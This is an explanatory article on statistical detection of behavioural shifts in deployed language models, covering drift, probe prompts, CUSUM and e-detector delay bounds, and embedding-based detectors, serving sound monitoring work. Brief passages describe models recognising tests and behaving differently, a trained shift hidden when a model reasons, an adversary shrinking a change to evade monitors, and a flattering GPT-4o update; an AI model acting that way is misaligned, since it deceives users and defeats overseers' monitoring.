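# Statistical anomaly detection on live language model output

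## What is monitored and what counts as a behavioural shift

Language models in public use, as chatbots, coding tools or services that other software calls, produce a continuous stream of answers. Statistical anomaly detection computes a number from those answers, such as their average length or the share that refuse a request, and raises an alarm when the number moves further than chance would explain. It is meant to detect a *behavioural shift*, which is a change in how a deployed model answers comparable requests, whatever the cause. Engineers already monitor response times and error rates in much the same way, but both can stay normal while the answers get worse, and users may then be the first to notice.

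### One request through a deployed service

Suppose a customer asks an online pharmacy's support assistant, "Can I take ibuprofen with this cold medicine?" The pharmacy's product code receives the question, fetches the earlier turns of the conversation, puts the company's standing instructions (the *system prompt*) in front of them, and chooses settings such as how long the model should reason before it answers. It sends everything to the model provider, where a router picks a model version and a group of machines. The model uses its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A sampling step picks one token, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The chips that do these calculations usually serve many customers at once. The customer gets a paragraph of advice, and the server logs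 HTTP status 200, the code for success.

A change at any of these layers can alter the paragraph without changing the status code. The system prompt is the easiest to change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an added instruction that told Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, to keep final responses under 100 words unless the task needed more. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The same post describes a fault in the product code that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, which made the assistant seem forgetful.

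*FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a similar fault in the software that sits between applications and model providers. Two processes serving the same conversation each read the history, added a turn and wrote the result back, so the second write erased the turn the first had added. The model then answered from an incomplete conversation, and every request returned status 200. The catalogue is small, with five faults collected by employees of one company. It has a category for changes in the model itself, but Pandey and Singh left it empty because they found no case documented well enough to include.

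Changes in routing, weights and sampling have all altered model behaviour at the larger providers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, the switch between its fast and its slower reasoning models broke, and the model "seemed way dumber", as chief executive Sam Altman put it in Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o's weights that made the model markedly more flattering. Outside customers may get no notice of this kind of change because, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out, providers replace weights, safety policies and serving software behind an unchanged address. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports a compiler error in the sampling step that narrows the choice to the most probable tokens, which affected requests to one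 Claude model for almost two weeks.

Hardware is the least obvious layer. Computers round numbers, so the order in which parallel chips add them can change the result slightly, which is enough to change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four open models in 12 configurations that differed only in the type of chip, the number of chips and the number of requests processed together. The software always took the most probable token, which should give identical answers. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy still varied, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on a set of competition mathematics problems and about 1 point on a set of 500 problems. Much of that difference probably comes from the number of problems, since changes to individual answers mostly cancel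 out over a larger set. Providers also process different customers' requests in shared batches, which *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) names as a main reason why identical requests get different replies. A monitor therefore has to tolerate some variation even when nobody has changed the system.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records up to February 2024. In 14.5% of the severe incidents, the service returned bad output without reporting an error, sometimes because a faulty chip had produced gibberish. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes *operational* monitoring, which checks whether the infrastructure maintains its level of service, from *functionality* monitoring, which checks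 whether the system still works as intended. Behavioural shifts fall under functionality monitoring, where workshop participants consulted for the report complained of missing baselines and no agreed thresholds for action.

### Shift, drift and chance

A number computed from answers can also move because the questions changed. This is *input drift*: users ask different things and the model stays the same. The overall rate of any kind of answer is a weighted sum,

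P(answer) = Σ P(request) × P(answer | request),

taken over all kinds of request. Input drift changes the first factor and a behavioural shift changes the second.

Suppose 10% of the pharmacy's requests concern dosage, and the assistant refuses 30% of those and 1% of everything else. The overall refusal rate is 3.9%. In flu season, dosage questions double to 20% of requests, and the overall rate rises to 6.8% even though the model hasn't changed. If instead the mix of questions stays the same and a model update raises refusals on dosage questions from 30% to 59%, the overall rate is also 6.8%, so that rate alone can't show whether the questions or the model changed.

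The remedy is to compare responses to similar requests. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes storing the distribution of responses for each condition and measuring its distance from the distribution seen later. For an outcome with two values, refused or answered, one such distance (total variation) is the absolute difference between the two refusal rates. For dosage questions, it is 0 in flu season and 0.29 after the update. The paper states its assumption that requests grouped together are equivalent in meaning. If flu season also brings riskier dosage questions, input drift within the group can change the refusal rate even when the model has not changed.

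Shifts also differ in pace. A provider may replace a model overnight, in which case the distribution changes at a clear moment, called the *change point*. Or the pharmacy's staff may add an individually harmless sentence to the system prompt every week, which the teaching text *LLM-Specific Monitoring & Drift Detection* calls prompt drift. If refusals then rise by half a percentage point a week, a comparison with the previous week will probably miss the change because half a point looks like noise. A comparison with the original sample will show a rise of ten points after twenty weeks. Staged releases can also make a sudden change look gradual in the totals, for example when it reaches 5% of users on Monday and all of them by Friday. At Anthropic, three changes reached different slices of traffic on different schedules, and their combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

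One odd answer is not evidence of a behavioural shift. A model's answers vary because they are sampled, so a shift is a change in their distribution, and detecting it takes many answers. If the assistant normally gets a particular question wrong 5 times in 100, then 100 repetitions have a 99.4% chance of containing at least one wrong answer, and a customer's screenshot of one doesn't show that the model has changed. Twenty or more wrong answers in 100 would occur by chance only about once in ten million such runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends measuring this ordinary variation directly with a *null test*, which draws two independent samples from the same unchanged model, compares them as though they came from different dates, and treats any difference as noise.

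### Live traffic and probe prompts

A passive monitor samples *live traffic*, the real requests and answers that pass through the system. An active monitor sends *probe prompts*, fixed test requests repeated on a schedule, and checks whether the answers change. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using both, combining alerts on production metrics with "canary" prompts that bring out a model's characteristic behaviour, because otherwise regressions "go undetected until users complain".

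Probes repeat the same questions, so input drift cannot explain a change in the outputs. The operator can also choose questions with known answers, which live traffic rarely provides. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a deployed system does not observe its own accuracy.

Probes can miss a fault because of the route they take or what they contain. During the Claude Code complaints, a probe sent straight to Anthropic's API would have found nothing wrong, because the faults were in the product and did not affect the API. A single short question would also have missed the bug that appeared only after an idle hour. Probes can also miss a shift with a small *affected share*, the fraction of traffic it touches. If a fault hits 1% of requests at random, a batch of 100 probes has a 37% chance of missing it, whereas a million live requests contain about 10,000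 affected answers.

The model's settings can also affect whether a shift is visible. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on harmful medical advice. Up to a fairly high dose, its answers to probes looked normal when it reasoned first, but the shift appeared when reasoning was switched off. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Answers to Kaplan's most test-like probes drifted no less than answers to the rest, which is mildly reassuring, though he does not rule the problem out.

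Live traffic covers everything users do, including long conversations and uncommon languages. However, its inputs drift over time, it has no correct answers to compare outputs against, and it contains private content that the operator may not be allowed to read.

### What a monitor can count

Either source yields text, and the monitor has to reduce the text to numbers. These are the usual candidates:

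| Quantity | How to get it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Count words or tokens | Hardware changes alone can move it in reasoning models |
| Refusal rate | Match stock phrases or run a classifier | More users asking for forbidden things |
| Valid format | Try to parse the output, for example as JSON | Well-formed answers with wrong content |
| Word and topic counts | Count answers that contain a word or fall under a subject | New interests among users |
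| Embeddings | Measure how far the answers have moved in a space of meanings | An alarm leaves open what changed |
| AI-judge scores | Have a second model rate a sample of answers | The judge's blind spots, or an update to the judge |
| Thumbs-down rate | Divide negative ratings by all ratings | Few users rate, and the unhappy rate more |

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that texts similar in meaning lie close together. The monitoring-software company Evidently AI describes two simple ways to use embeddings to compare an older sample of texts with a newer one. The first is to average the embeddings in each sample and measure the distance between the averages. The second is to train a classifier to predict which sample a text came from. If its predictions are much better than chance, the samples differ.

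An *AI judge*, a language model that scores or labels another model's answers, can assess qualities that word counts can't measure, such as whether the pharmacy's advice was safe. Because judging costs money, operators usually judge only a sample of requests. *LLM-Specific Monitoring & Drift Detection* suggests 1 to 5%. Kaplan argues that the judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they stay constant, unless the judge cannot detect any part of the change.

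None of these quantities is the same as quality, and some can improve while quality falls. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* followed GPT-4o-mini through long dialogues in which its accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08. Over the same turns, its answer-stability score rose from 0.94 to 0.98 because the failing model kept giving similar replies. An alarm for falling stability would not have gone off. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites the opposite case from a study by Pandey, in which accuracy held at 0.86 to 0.88 while output diversity fell 6.5-fold. User ratings can also mislead. People who tried OpenAI's more flattering GPT-4o before its release seemed to like it, and the company launched it partly on that evidence.

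### Alarms, delays and the lead over users

A monitor needs a *baseline*, an earlier sample of answers, to detect that a number has changed. If the baseline is collected after a fault began, the fault will look normal. In the GPT-4o-mini dialogues, much of the collapse came within the first 20 turns, before any detector had a baseline.

The operator then sets a threshold, which involves a trade-off between *false alarms* (alarms when nothing has changed) and *detection delay* (the time, or the number of answers, between a real change and the alarm). Chen and colleagues describe a Microsoft monitor that opens an incident when more than 4% of calls fail within 60 minutes. Lowering the 4% or shortening the hour would catch real problems sooner but cause more false alarms. The same trade-off applies to monitoring refusals or embeddings, where the normal level is harder to know.

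"Before users do" can be made into a measurement as well:

lead time = time of the alarm − time of the first credible public report.

A negative lead time means that the alarm went off before a user published a convincing example of the shift. If a shift begins on Monday at 9:00, the alarm goes off on Tuesday at 15:00 and a user publishes a convincing example on Wednesday at 10:00, the detection delay is 30 hours and the lead time is −19 hours. If the user had posted on Tuesday morning, the detection delay would still have been 30 hours, but the lead time would have been positive.

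Popular services attract complaints every day, so the earliest complaint after a change may be a coincidence. Anthropic found the early Claude Code reports hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. A reasonable standard for a credible complaint is a dated report with an example that other people can reproduce or that the provider later confirms. Some reports clearly meet this standard. In *Model output quality* (2025), an incident log, Anthropic thanks users for detailed accounts that helped it isolate two bugs. The alarm should come from a threshold fixed in advance, since almost any fault is visible in some chart once engineers know where to look.

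Most published evidence is coarser than this. Chen and colleagues found that people, whether engineers or customers, raised 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, against 13.7% in its other cloud services. These figures cover outages and slow responses as well as bad answers, and they don't include when each incident was raised. Public records can also understate how often monitors detect a shift before users do, because a shift caught early enough for engineers to reverse may never be reported publicly.

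## How quickly statistics can detect a change

Long before language models, factory inspectors sampling goods from a production line faced the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. Statisticians developed a theory of it called *sequential change detection*. In this theory, observations arrive one at a time, their distribution changes at an unknown moment, and a rule determines after each observation whether to raise an alarm. For a language model, the theory gives the number of answers a monitor needs to detect a shift of a given size.

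### Adding up weak evidence

The simplest rule, the Shewhart chart, compares each new observation or batch with a fixed limit, such as Microsoft's 4% limit on failed calls. Such rules catch large changes well. However, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) points out that they ignore past observations, so a shift too small to cross the limit in any one batch can go undetected for months.

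E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published a remedy in 1954, the *cumulative sum* or CUSUM, which adds up the evidence from all recent observations. Take the pharmacy assistant again. It normally refuses 30% of dosage questions, and the staff want to detect a rise to 59%. A refusal is 0.59/0.30 = 1.97 times as probable after such a change as before it, and an ordinary answer is 0.41/0.70 = 0.59 times as probable. CUSUM takes the natural logarithm of this *likelihood ratio*, so a refusal adds 0.68 to a running total and an ordinary answer subtracts 0.53. Whenever the total would fall below zero, it restarts from zero:

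W(n) = max(0, W(n−1) + ln[p₁(x) / p₀(x)]), with W(0) = 0.

Here x is the nth answer, p₀ gives its probability under the baseline and p₁ its probability after the change. The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold. Five answers might go like this:

| Answer | Evidence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.53 | 0 (instead of −0.53) |
| Refusal | +0.68 | 0.68 |
| Refusal | +0.68 | 1.35 |
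| Ordinary | −0.53 | 0.82 |
| Refusal | +0.68 | 1.49 |

As long as the assistant refuses 30% of the questions, the evidence averages −0.17 per answer and the total stays near zero. Once it refuses 59%, the evidence averages +0.18 and the total climbs. Without the restart at zero, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total, which evidence of a real change would first have to cancel.

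Xie and colleagues illustrate the choice of threshold with simulated data whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after observation 500, a change too small to see in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have been faster but would have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

### The shortest possible delay

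The usual measure of false alarms is the *average run length*, the mean number of observations between them when nothing has changed. Among rules with the same average run length, none has the shortest delay for every possible time of change, as the review *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, therefore judged each rule by its worst case, meaning the change time and the earlier observations that make its average delay longest. For long average run lengths, the best achievable delay is

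delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D,

where D is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* per answer, D = Σ p₁(x) ln[p₁(x) / p₀(x)]. This is the average amount by which each answer raises the CUSUM total after the change. The formula is then a distance divided by a speed, because a threshold of ln(average run length) is high enough to keep false alarms that rare. Lorden proved that CUSUM attains the minimum in the limit of very rare false alarms. According to Xie and colleagues, later work showed that a slightly modified version is optimal at any false-alarm rate.

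For the pharmacy, D is 0.18. If the staff accept one false alarm per 10,000 dosage questions, the delay is about 9.2/0.18, or 51 questions. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 13 questions to the delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length.

A much subtler change gives a better idea of what volume can do. As an illustration, let a word that normally appears in 1 of every 10,000 answers start to appear in 2.75. Then

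D = 0.000275 × ln(2.75) + 0.999725 × ln(0.999725 / 0.9999) ≈ 0.000103.

At a rate of one false alarm per billion answers, the detection delay is about 200,000 answers (20.7/0.000103). About 55 of those answers would contain the word, compared with the usual 20. A service that gives 100 million answers a day produces 200,000 in three minutes, while one that gives 10,000 a day takes 20 days.

The formula is an approximation, but it is close in this example. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) derives an upper bound that holds for any threshold, and here that bound is about 227,000 answers. The paper also notes that the standard threshold can be stricter than necessary, so an operator who knows the baseline well could lower it and detect the change sooner.

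The operator doesn't have to guess which word will change, because the monitor can count many words at once. Counting 100,000 different words creates 100,000 times as many opportunities for a false alarm, so each counter's threshold must rise by ln(100,000), or about 11.5, to compensate. In the example, this lengthens the delay from 200,000 answers to about 310,000. A large service usually produces enough answers to detect a change if the monitor is already counting the right quantity.

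If a fault doesn't change the measured quantity, D is zero and collecting more answers won't help detect it. For example, a fault could send each pharmacy customer the reply meant for someone else. Every word count, refusal rate and average length would stay the same, because only the pairing of questions and answers would have changed. *CHASM* (Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example of the same difficulty, in which two processes have identical variances and differ only in how each value depends on the one before.

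More often, a monitor captures some of the evidence and loses the rest. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured this within single answers by counting the tokens between the start of an unsupported statement and the alarm. He computed 33 measurements for each token and estimated that together they carry 3.5 units of evidence per token. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. His fastest detector took 11.5 tokens and caught only 24% of the onsets. When missed onsets are included, the delay across his detectors was 56 to 66 tokens. Most of the loss came from compressing the 33 measurements into one score, which retained 0.78 of the 3.5 units. Itkin treats the 1.3 tokens as an order-of-magnitude estimate because it rests on a simplified model of the measurements.

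### Faults that touch few answers

Many faults affect only part of the traffic, which weakens the evidence more than one might expect. Say that an AI judge scores the answers, the scores have a standard deviation σ, and a fault lowers the score of each affected answer by Δ. If the affected share is s, the mean score falls by sΔ. For a small shift in the mean of roughly normal scores, the evidence per answer is

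D ≈ (sΔ)² / 2σ².

The number of scored answers needed to detect a fault is inversely proportional to the square of the share of traffic it affects, because a smaller share moves the mean less while the noise from unaffected answers stays the same. A fault that touches 0.8% of traffic therefore needs about 400 times (20 squared) as many answers as one that touches 16%. If the fault lowers scores by one standard deviation and the operator allows one false alarm per billion, detection takes about 1,600 scored answers at 16% and 650,000 at 0.8%. An operator who pays to judge only 1% of traffic would wait for 65 million answers to detect the smaller fault, or about 16 hours at 100 million a day. Most of that wait comes from the limited judging budget.

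Monitoring parts of the traffic separately can recover most of the loss. If the affected 0.8% all pass through one group of servers, a monitor for that group measures the undiluted shift. With 125 groups of equal size, and thresholds raised to allow for 125 monitors, it would need about 51 scored answers from the faulty group, or roughly 6,400 across all groups. The split has to match the fault. Splitting by server group doesn't help detect a fault that affects 0.8% of customers in every group.

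Dilution also slows detection less when a fault leaves a mark that normal answers almost never contain, such as a string of characters in the wrong script. If the mark normally occurs in one answer per million and the fault always produces it, the delays are about 320 answers when the fault affects 0.8% of answers and 12 when it affects 16%, a ratio of 28 instead of 400.

Under the square law, halving the shift in a mean score quadruples the detection delay, so anyone who wants to hide a change can make the shift smaller. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) studies this problem by revisiting Lorden's result for the case where the changed distribution moves closer to the baseline as the required average run length grows.

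### A probability instead of an alarm

CUSUM either raises an alarm or doesn't, and its user has to specify the change in advance. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) calculates a probability for every possible time since the last change. It calls this time the *run length*, which is unrelated to the average run length between false alarms.

Suppose the pharmacy records its refusals each day. For every possible run length (zero days since the last change, one day, two days and so on), the algorithm keeps a separate forecast based only on the data since that supposed change. When a new count arrives, the algorithm multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability its forecast gave to that count. It then splits each result between two possibilities, that the run continues and that a change occurs now, using a *hazard function*, the assumed chance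 of a change at each step. Finally, it rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

If the operator expects one change every 250 days, the hazard, or daily probability of a change, is 0.4%. If a day's refusals are 50 times as probable under a new rate as under the old one, the probability of a change rises to about 17%. A second such day raises it to about 91%. The algorithm also estimates when the change happened, which helps the operator search for a cause. It averages over a range of possible refusal rates, so the operator doesn't have to specify the new rate beforehand.

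Adams and MacKay tried the method on measurements from a drilled well, stock-market returns from 1972 to 1975 and a century of coal-mining disasters. The inferred changes in the well data matched visible jumps, but they didn't count false alarms or compare delays with those of CUSUM. The method also assumes that observations between changes are independent and follow one distribution. Its main weakness as an alarm is its reliance on an assumed hazard, the probability of a change at each step. According to Xie and colleagues, raising the alarm when the probability that a change has occurred passes a threshold gives the shortest average delay for a given chance of a false alarm, provided that changes follow the assumed probabilities and the distributions before and after the change are known. But an operator rarely knows how often silent faults occur, and a wrong hazard makes the reported probability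 wrong.

### Testing every day

A team without a statistician would probably use a simpler method. Every morning it would run an ordinary two-sample test to check whether yesterday's answers and the baseline could come from the same distribution, and raise an alarm if the result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. That 5% applies to one test on a sample of fixed size. Over 14 independent daily tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, and over 30 days it is 79%. If the team instead pools all the data so far and retests it each morning, the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, but a false alarm is still certain eventually if the testing continues indefinitely.

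*Testing by betting* avoids this. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, build their auditing test on it. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. In the pharmacy example, the gambler can use the likelihood ratios from before, so each refusal multiplies the wealth by 1.97 and each ordinary answer multiplies it by 0.59. If the refusal rate is still 30%, the average multiplier is

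0.30 × (0.59/0.30) + 0.70 × (0.41/0.70) = 1,

and the gambler can't expect to gain. If the rate has risen to 59%, the wealth typically grows by about 20% per answer.

The sequence of amounts is a *wealth process*, and it is an example of an *e-process*. An e-process is a quantity that never goes below zero and whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed, whatever rule decides when to stop. *Ville's inequality*, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often such a gambler gets lucky:

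P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

An operator who raises the alarm when the wealth reaches $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Because this limit covers the whole monitoring period, it solves the problem of daily testing. The operator can check after every answer, stop early or continue for longer than planned, and the chance of a false alarm is still at most 1%.

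### One false alarm ever, or one per million answers

A single gambler is slow to detect a change that comes late, because the gambler's wealth shrinks by about 16% per answer while the refusal rate is normal. If 1,000 normal answers come before the change, the gambler needs around 950 answers after it just to win back the losses.

Shin and colleagues solve this by adding a new gambler with a fresh $1 at every answer and monitoring their combined wealth. If L is the likelihood ratio for the latest answer, the combined wealth M follows

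M(n) = L × (M(n−1) + 1), with M(0) = 0.

This is an example of an *e-detector*. After a change, the newest gamblers have no old losses to recover, so their wealth comes to make up most of the total. Restarting at zero protects CUSUM in a similar way. The guarantee is different, though, because money keeps coming in. In a fair game, the gamblers' average combined wealth can't exceed the average amount they have paid in, which is $1 per answer. If the alarm goes off when they hold 1/α dollars, they must have paid in at least that much on average, so the average run length is at least 1/α answers.

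The same threshold therefore gives very different guarantees against false alarms. With a threshold of 1,000, a single gambler has at most a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor, while an e-detector may raise one every 1,000 answers on average. False alarms can also come early even when the average run length is long, because the waiting times for them are roughly exponential under the standard rules. A monitor that averages one false alarm in 1,000 days has about a 10% chance of one in the first 100 days and a 63% chance of one within the 1,000.

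A lifetime bound is also possible with many gamblers. Shin and colleagues give each newcomer less than $1, and the amounts never total more than $1. Gamblers who start later have less to bet with, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. With one natural choice of starting amounts, a 1% lifetime bound in the example of the word would raise the number of answers needed from 200,000 to about 450,000 if the change came after a billion answers. That increase is small for a large service. A lifetime bound suits an audit that ends with a verdict, such as whether a model still matches the version a regulator approved. For a monitor that starts again after every alarm, the average run length is more useful for planning because it gives the number of investigations to expect.

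### When the assumptions fail

The calculations so far assume independent answers, a known and constant baseline, and a known change. Live traffic violates all of these assumptions, and high volume makes some violations worse.

Much input drift follows the time of day and the day of the week. A CUSUM set to detect a rise from 1 to 2.75 per 10,000 answers tends to rise once the rate passes about 1.73. If the word's rate rises harmlessly to 2 per 10,000 every Saturday, the monitor will typically raise a false alarm within 11 minutes at 100 million answers a day. The average run length of a billion answers no longer applies, because it was calculated for a constant rate of 1. Higher volume speeds up these false alarms as well as the detection of faults.

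One fix is to let the baseline vary with the hour and the day of the week. Xie and colleagues describe a generalised CUSUM that allows this by replacing the fixed probabilities with ones that depend on earlier data. Another is to define "no change" as a range. Shin and colleagues do this with the score differences of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They count any average of −1 or lower as unchanged, even if it varies from game to game, and look for an average above 1. Their detector raised the alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. If the language model's operator counted any rate up to 2 per 10,000 as normal, the false-alarm guarantee would hold on Saturdays too, but the detection delay would grow about eightfold, to 1.6 million answers or 24 minutes.

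Comparing a word with other words removes changes they share. *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (Kulkarni, Perozzi and colleagues, 2014) measured each word in each period against the average of the whole vocabulary before searching for a change point. This doesn't remove the effect of an event that changes only a few words. In October 2012, for example, searches for both "hurricane" and "Sandy" jumped because Hurricane Sandy hit the United States.

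A concurrent comparison handles such events better. The operator sends a random part of the traffic to an older version of the system and tests whether its answers still have the same distribution as the current version's. Shin and colleagues point out that the two streams may drift before the change, provided that they drift together. The effects of a storm or a Saturday therefore cancel out, because they are the same in both streams. For the same reason, the comparison can't detect faults in components that both versions share.

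Repeated answers to one user are also a problem because they are not independent. If somebody working on a long document gets the word in ten consecutive answers, the CUSUM total rises by 10, and three such users in quick succession would push it past the threshold of 20.7. The formula counts these as 30 independent observations when there are closer to three, so false alarms become far more frequent than calculated. *Control Charts for Time-Dependent Categorical Processes* (Weiß, 2017) notes that research on monitoring categories, such as refused or answered, usually assumes independence over time. It describes one strategy of sampling at wider intervals while accounting for the dependence that remains within each sample. For a chatbot, the simplest fix is to count each user once a day. This makes the observations close to independent but leaves fewer of them, so detection takes longer.

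The baseline is an estimate. If a word's true rate is 1 per 10,000 answers, a sample of 100,000 should contain it about ten times, but there is a 7% chance that it will contain it five times or fewer. The monitor would then treat half the true rate or less as normal and drift towards an alarm although nothing had changed. With a million answers in the baseline, underestimating the rate by half or more is extremely unlikely. With less clean data, statistical methods can allow for the uncertainty. *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes* (Gordon and Pollak, 1997) constructs rules for a baseline that is known except for one parameter. *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) reverses the usual problem by fixing the delay that the operator will accept for a particular change and then making false alarms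 as rare as possible.

If the change differs from the one the monitor was tuned to detect, the false-alarm guarantee still holds, but detection can take much longer. The CUSUM tuned to 2.75 per 10,000 would almost never detect a rise to 1.5, which is below its turning point of 1.73. A mixture fixes this by averaging the evidence for several possible new rates. Lorden and Pollak (2005) note that this averaging preserves the lower bound on the average run length. In the example, using ten candidate rates would add at most about 22,000 answers to the delay if one of them is correct. Shin and colleagues warn that replacing the average with a maximum, which uses whichever rate fits best at each moment, generally loses the guarantee. Using the maximum can also require the monitor to store and reprocess old data.

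In a staged release, the change grows as more users are affected. If the release affects 5% of users on Monday and all of them by Friday, an answer on Monday provides, on average, 1/400 as much evidence of a small shift in a mean score as an answer on Friday. The delay formula assumes that the new distribution stays the same after the change, so a delay calculated for the full release will be too short if the operator counts from Monday.

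## Experiments with embedding-based drift and change-point detectors

Detectors that use embeddings usually compare whole windows of text, such as one day's answers with the baseline, and reduce each comparison to a single score with an alarm threshold. They do this because CUSUM needs one number per answer and a rough idea of how a fault will change it, while an embedding has several hundred numbers and nobody knows in advance which way a fault will move them.

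### Comparing two windows of text

The simplest score is the distance between the two windows' mean embeddings, either Euclidean (straight-line) distance or cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The raw score has no natural scale. For small windows, Evidently AI suggests measuring distances within the baseline and setting the threshold at their 95th percentile, which gives a false alarm in about one test in 20. Bruin (2025), in *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning*, found in simulations that such distances respond quickly to small shifts but soon level off, so moderate and large changes can produce similar scores.

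Changes can also cancel out in a mean. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) avoids this by comparing individual texts. It uses a *kernel*, a function that measures the similarity of two embeddings. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If x and x′ are texts from the old window P, and y and y′ are texts from the new window Q, then

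MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)],

where E stands for an average. The first two terms measure similarity within each window and the third measures similarity between them. If both windows come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is 0.

Suppose an embedding were a single number, with all old answers at 0 and the new ones split evenly between −1 and 1. Both means would be 0, but with σ = 1, MMD² would be 1 + 0.57 − 1.21 = 0.35. With σ = 10 it would be only 0.00007, because under such a wide kernel all these answers count as nearly the same. The choice of σ, the *bandwidth*, therefore determines which changes the detector can pick up.

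The third method trains a classifier to tell old texts from new ones, then measures its *AUC* on texts it hasn't seen. The AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random new text as more likely to be new than a random old one. Guessing gives 0.5, and Evidently AI mentions 0.55 as a possible alarm threshold.

Evidently AI compared these methods by adding increasing amounts of one kind of text to a sample. The added texts were toxic Wikipedia comments, news stories on one subject, and neutral food reviews among positive ones. The neutral reviews were the hardest to detect. Mean distance and MMD responded only weakly, and another method, which counts how many embedding components have shifted, missed the change. The company recommends the classifier as a default.

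### Cluster shares and 18 months of deployment

Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, described a fourth method, which the monitoring company Fiddler AI built into its platform. An algorithm called k-means sorts the baseline embeddings into a fixed number of clusters of nearby texts. Each new text then joins the cluster with the nearest centre, and the detector compares the new cluster shares Q with the old shares P using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

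JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q) / 2.

D is the KL divergence from the formula for detection delay. With logarithms to base 2, the score runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for windows with no clusters in common.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on newsgroup posts, online comments and Amazon food reviews. They created drift by changing the share of posts or comments from certain categories, and compared later years of reviews with those from 2006 and 2007. Embeddings from OpenAI's models of the time and Google's Universal Sentence Encoder responded well to drift, while those from the older Word2Vec did poorly. Adding clusters made the detector more sensitive, but the gain levelled off between 6 and 10 clusters. Those embedding models are now outdated, but the 18 months of deployment are still informative.

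One customer, an online design platform, used the system to monitor what people typed into its search bar. The baseline held 500,000 queries. The detector then computed one score a day for two and a half months, covering 1.3 million queries in total. In the fifth week the score rose and stayed high. Most of the rise came from one cluster of gibberish and non-English queries. The customer traced it to a change in how its data pipeline handled those queries, so the inputs had really changed, but users hadn't caused it. Gupta and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the system raised or how many days it took to detect the change.

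Fiddler's customers wanted to know the reason for an alarm as well as its size, so Fiddler added example texts from each cluster, lists of each cluster's most distinctive words, and a two-dimensional map of the embeddings. Alarms based on cluster shares are easier to explain because they already point to a group of texts, whereas a mean distance or an MMD value doesn't.

*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system in a productivity suite with hundreds of millions of users. Like the search-bar monitor, it examines user inputs. A language model and some automatic rules assign fixed labels to each request along 21 dimensions, such as intent, tone and expected output. The system compares the label shares with those of the company's test sets to check whether the tests still resemble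 real use. It rescales each distance between the two by what random reshuffling would produce, so that 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than chance. Engineers can read the labels directly, but the system will miss any change that no label covers.

### Changes that leave the mean in place

*Persistent homology* describes the shape of a cloud of points. As *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) explains, the method connects points within a certain distance of each other and gradually increases that distance. It records the distances at which separate groups merge and at which loops appear and close.

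If four text embeddings lie at −3, −1, 1 and 3 on a line, joining nearest neighbours into clusters gives merging distances of 2, 2 and 2. If the embeddings instead form pairs at −3 and 3, their mean is still 0, but the merging distances become 0, 0 and 6. A detector can raise an alarm when these distances differ too much from those of the baseline.

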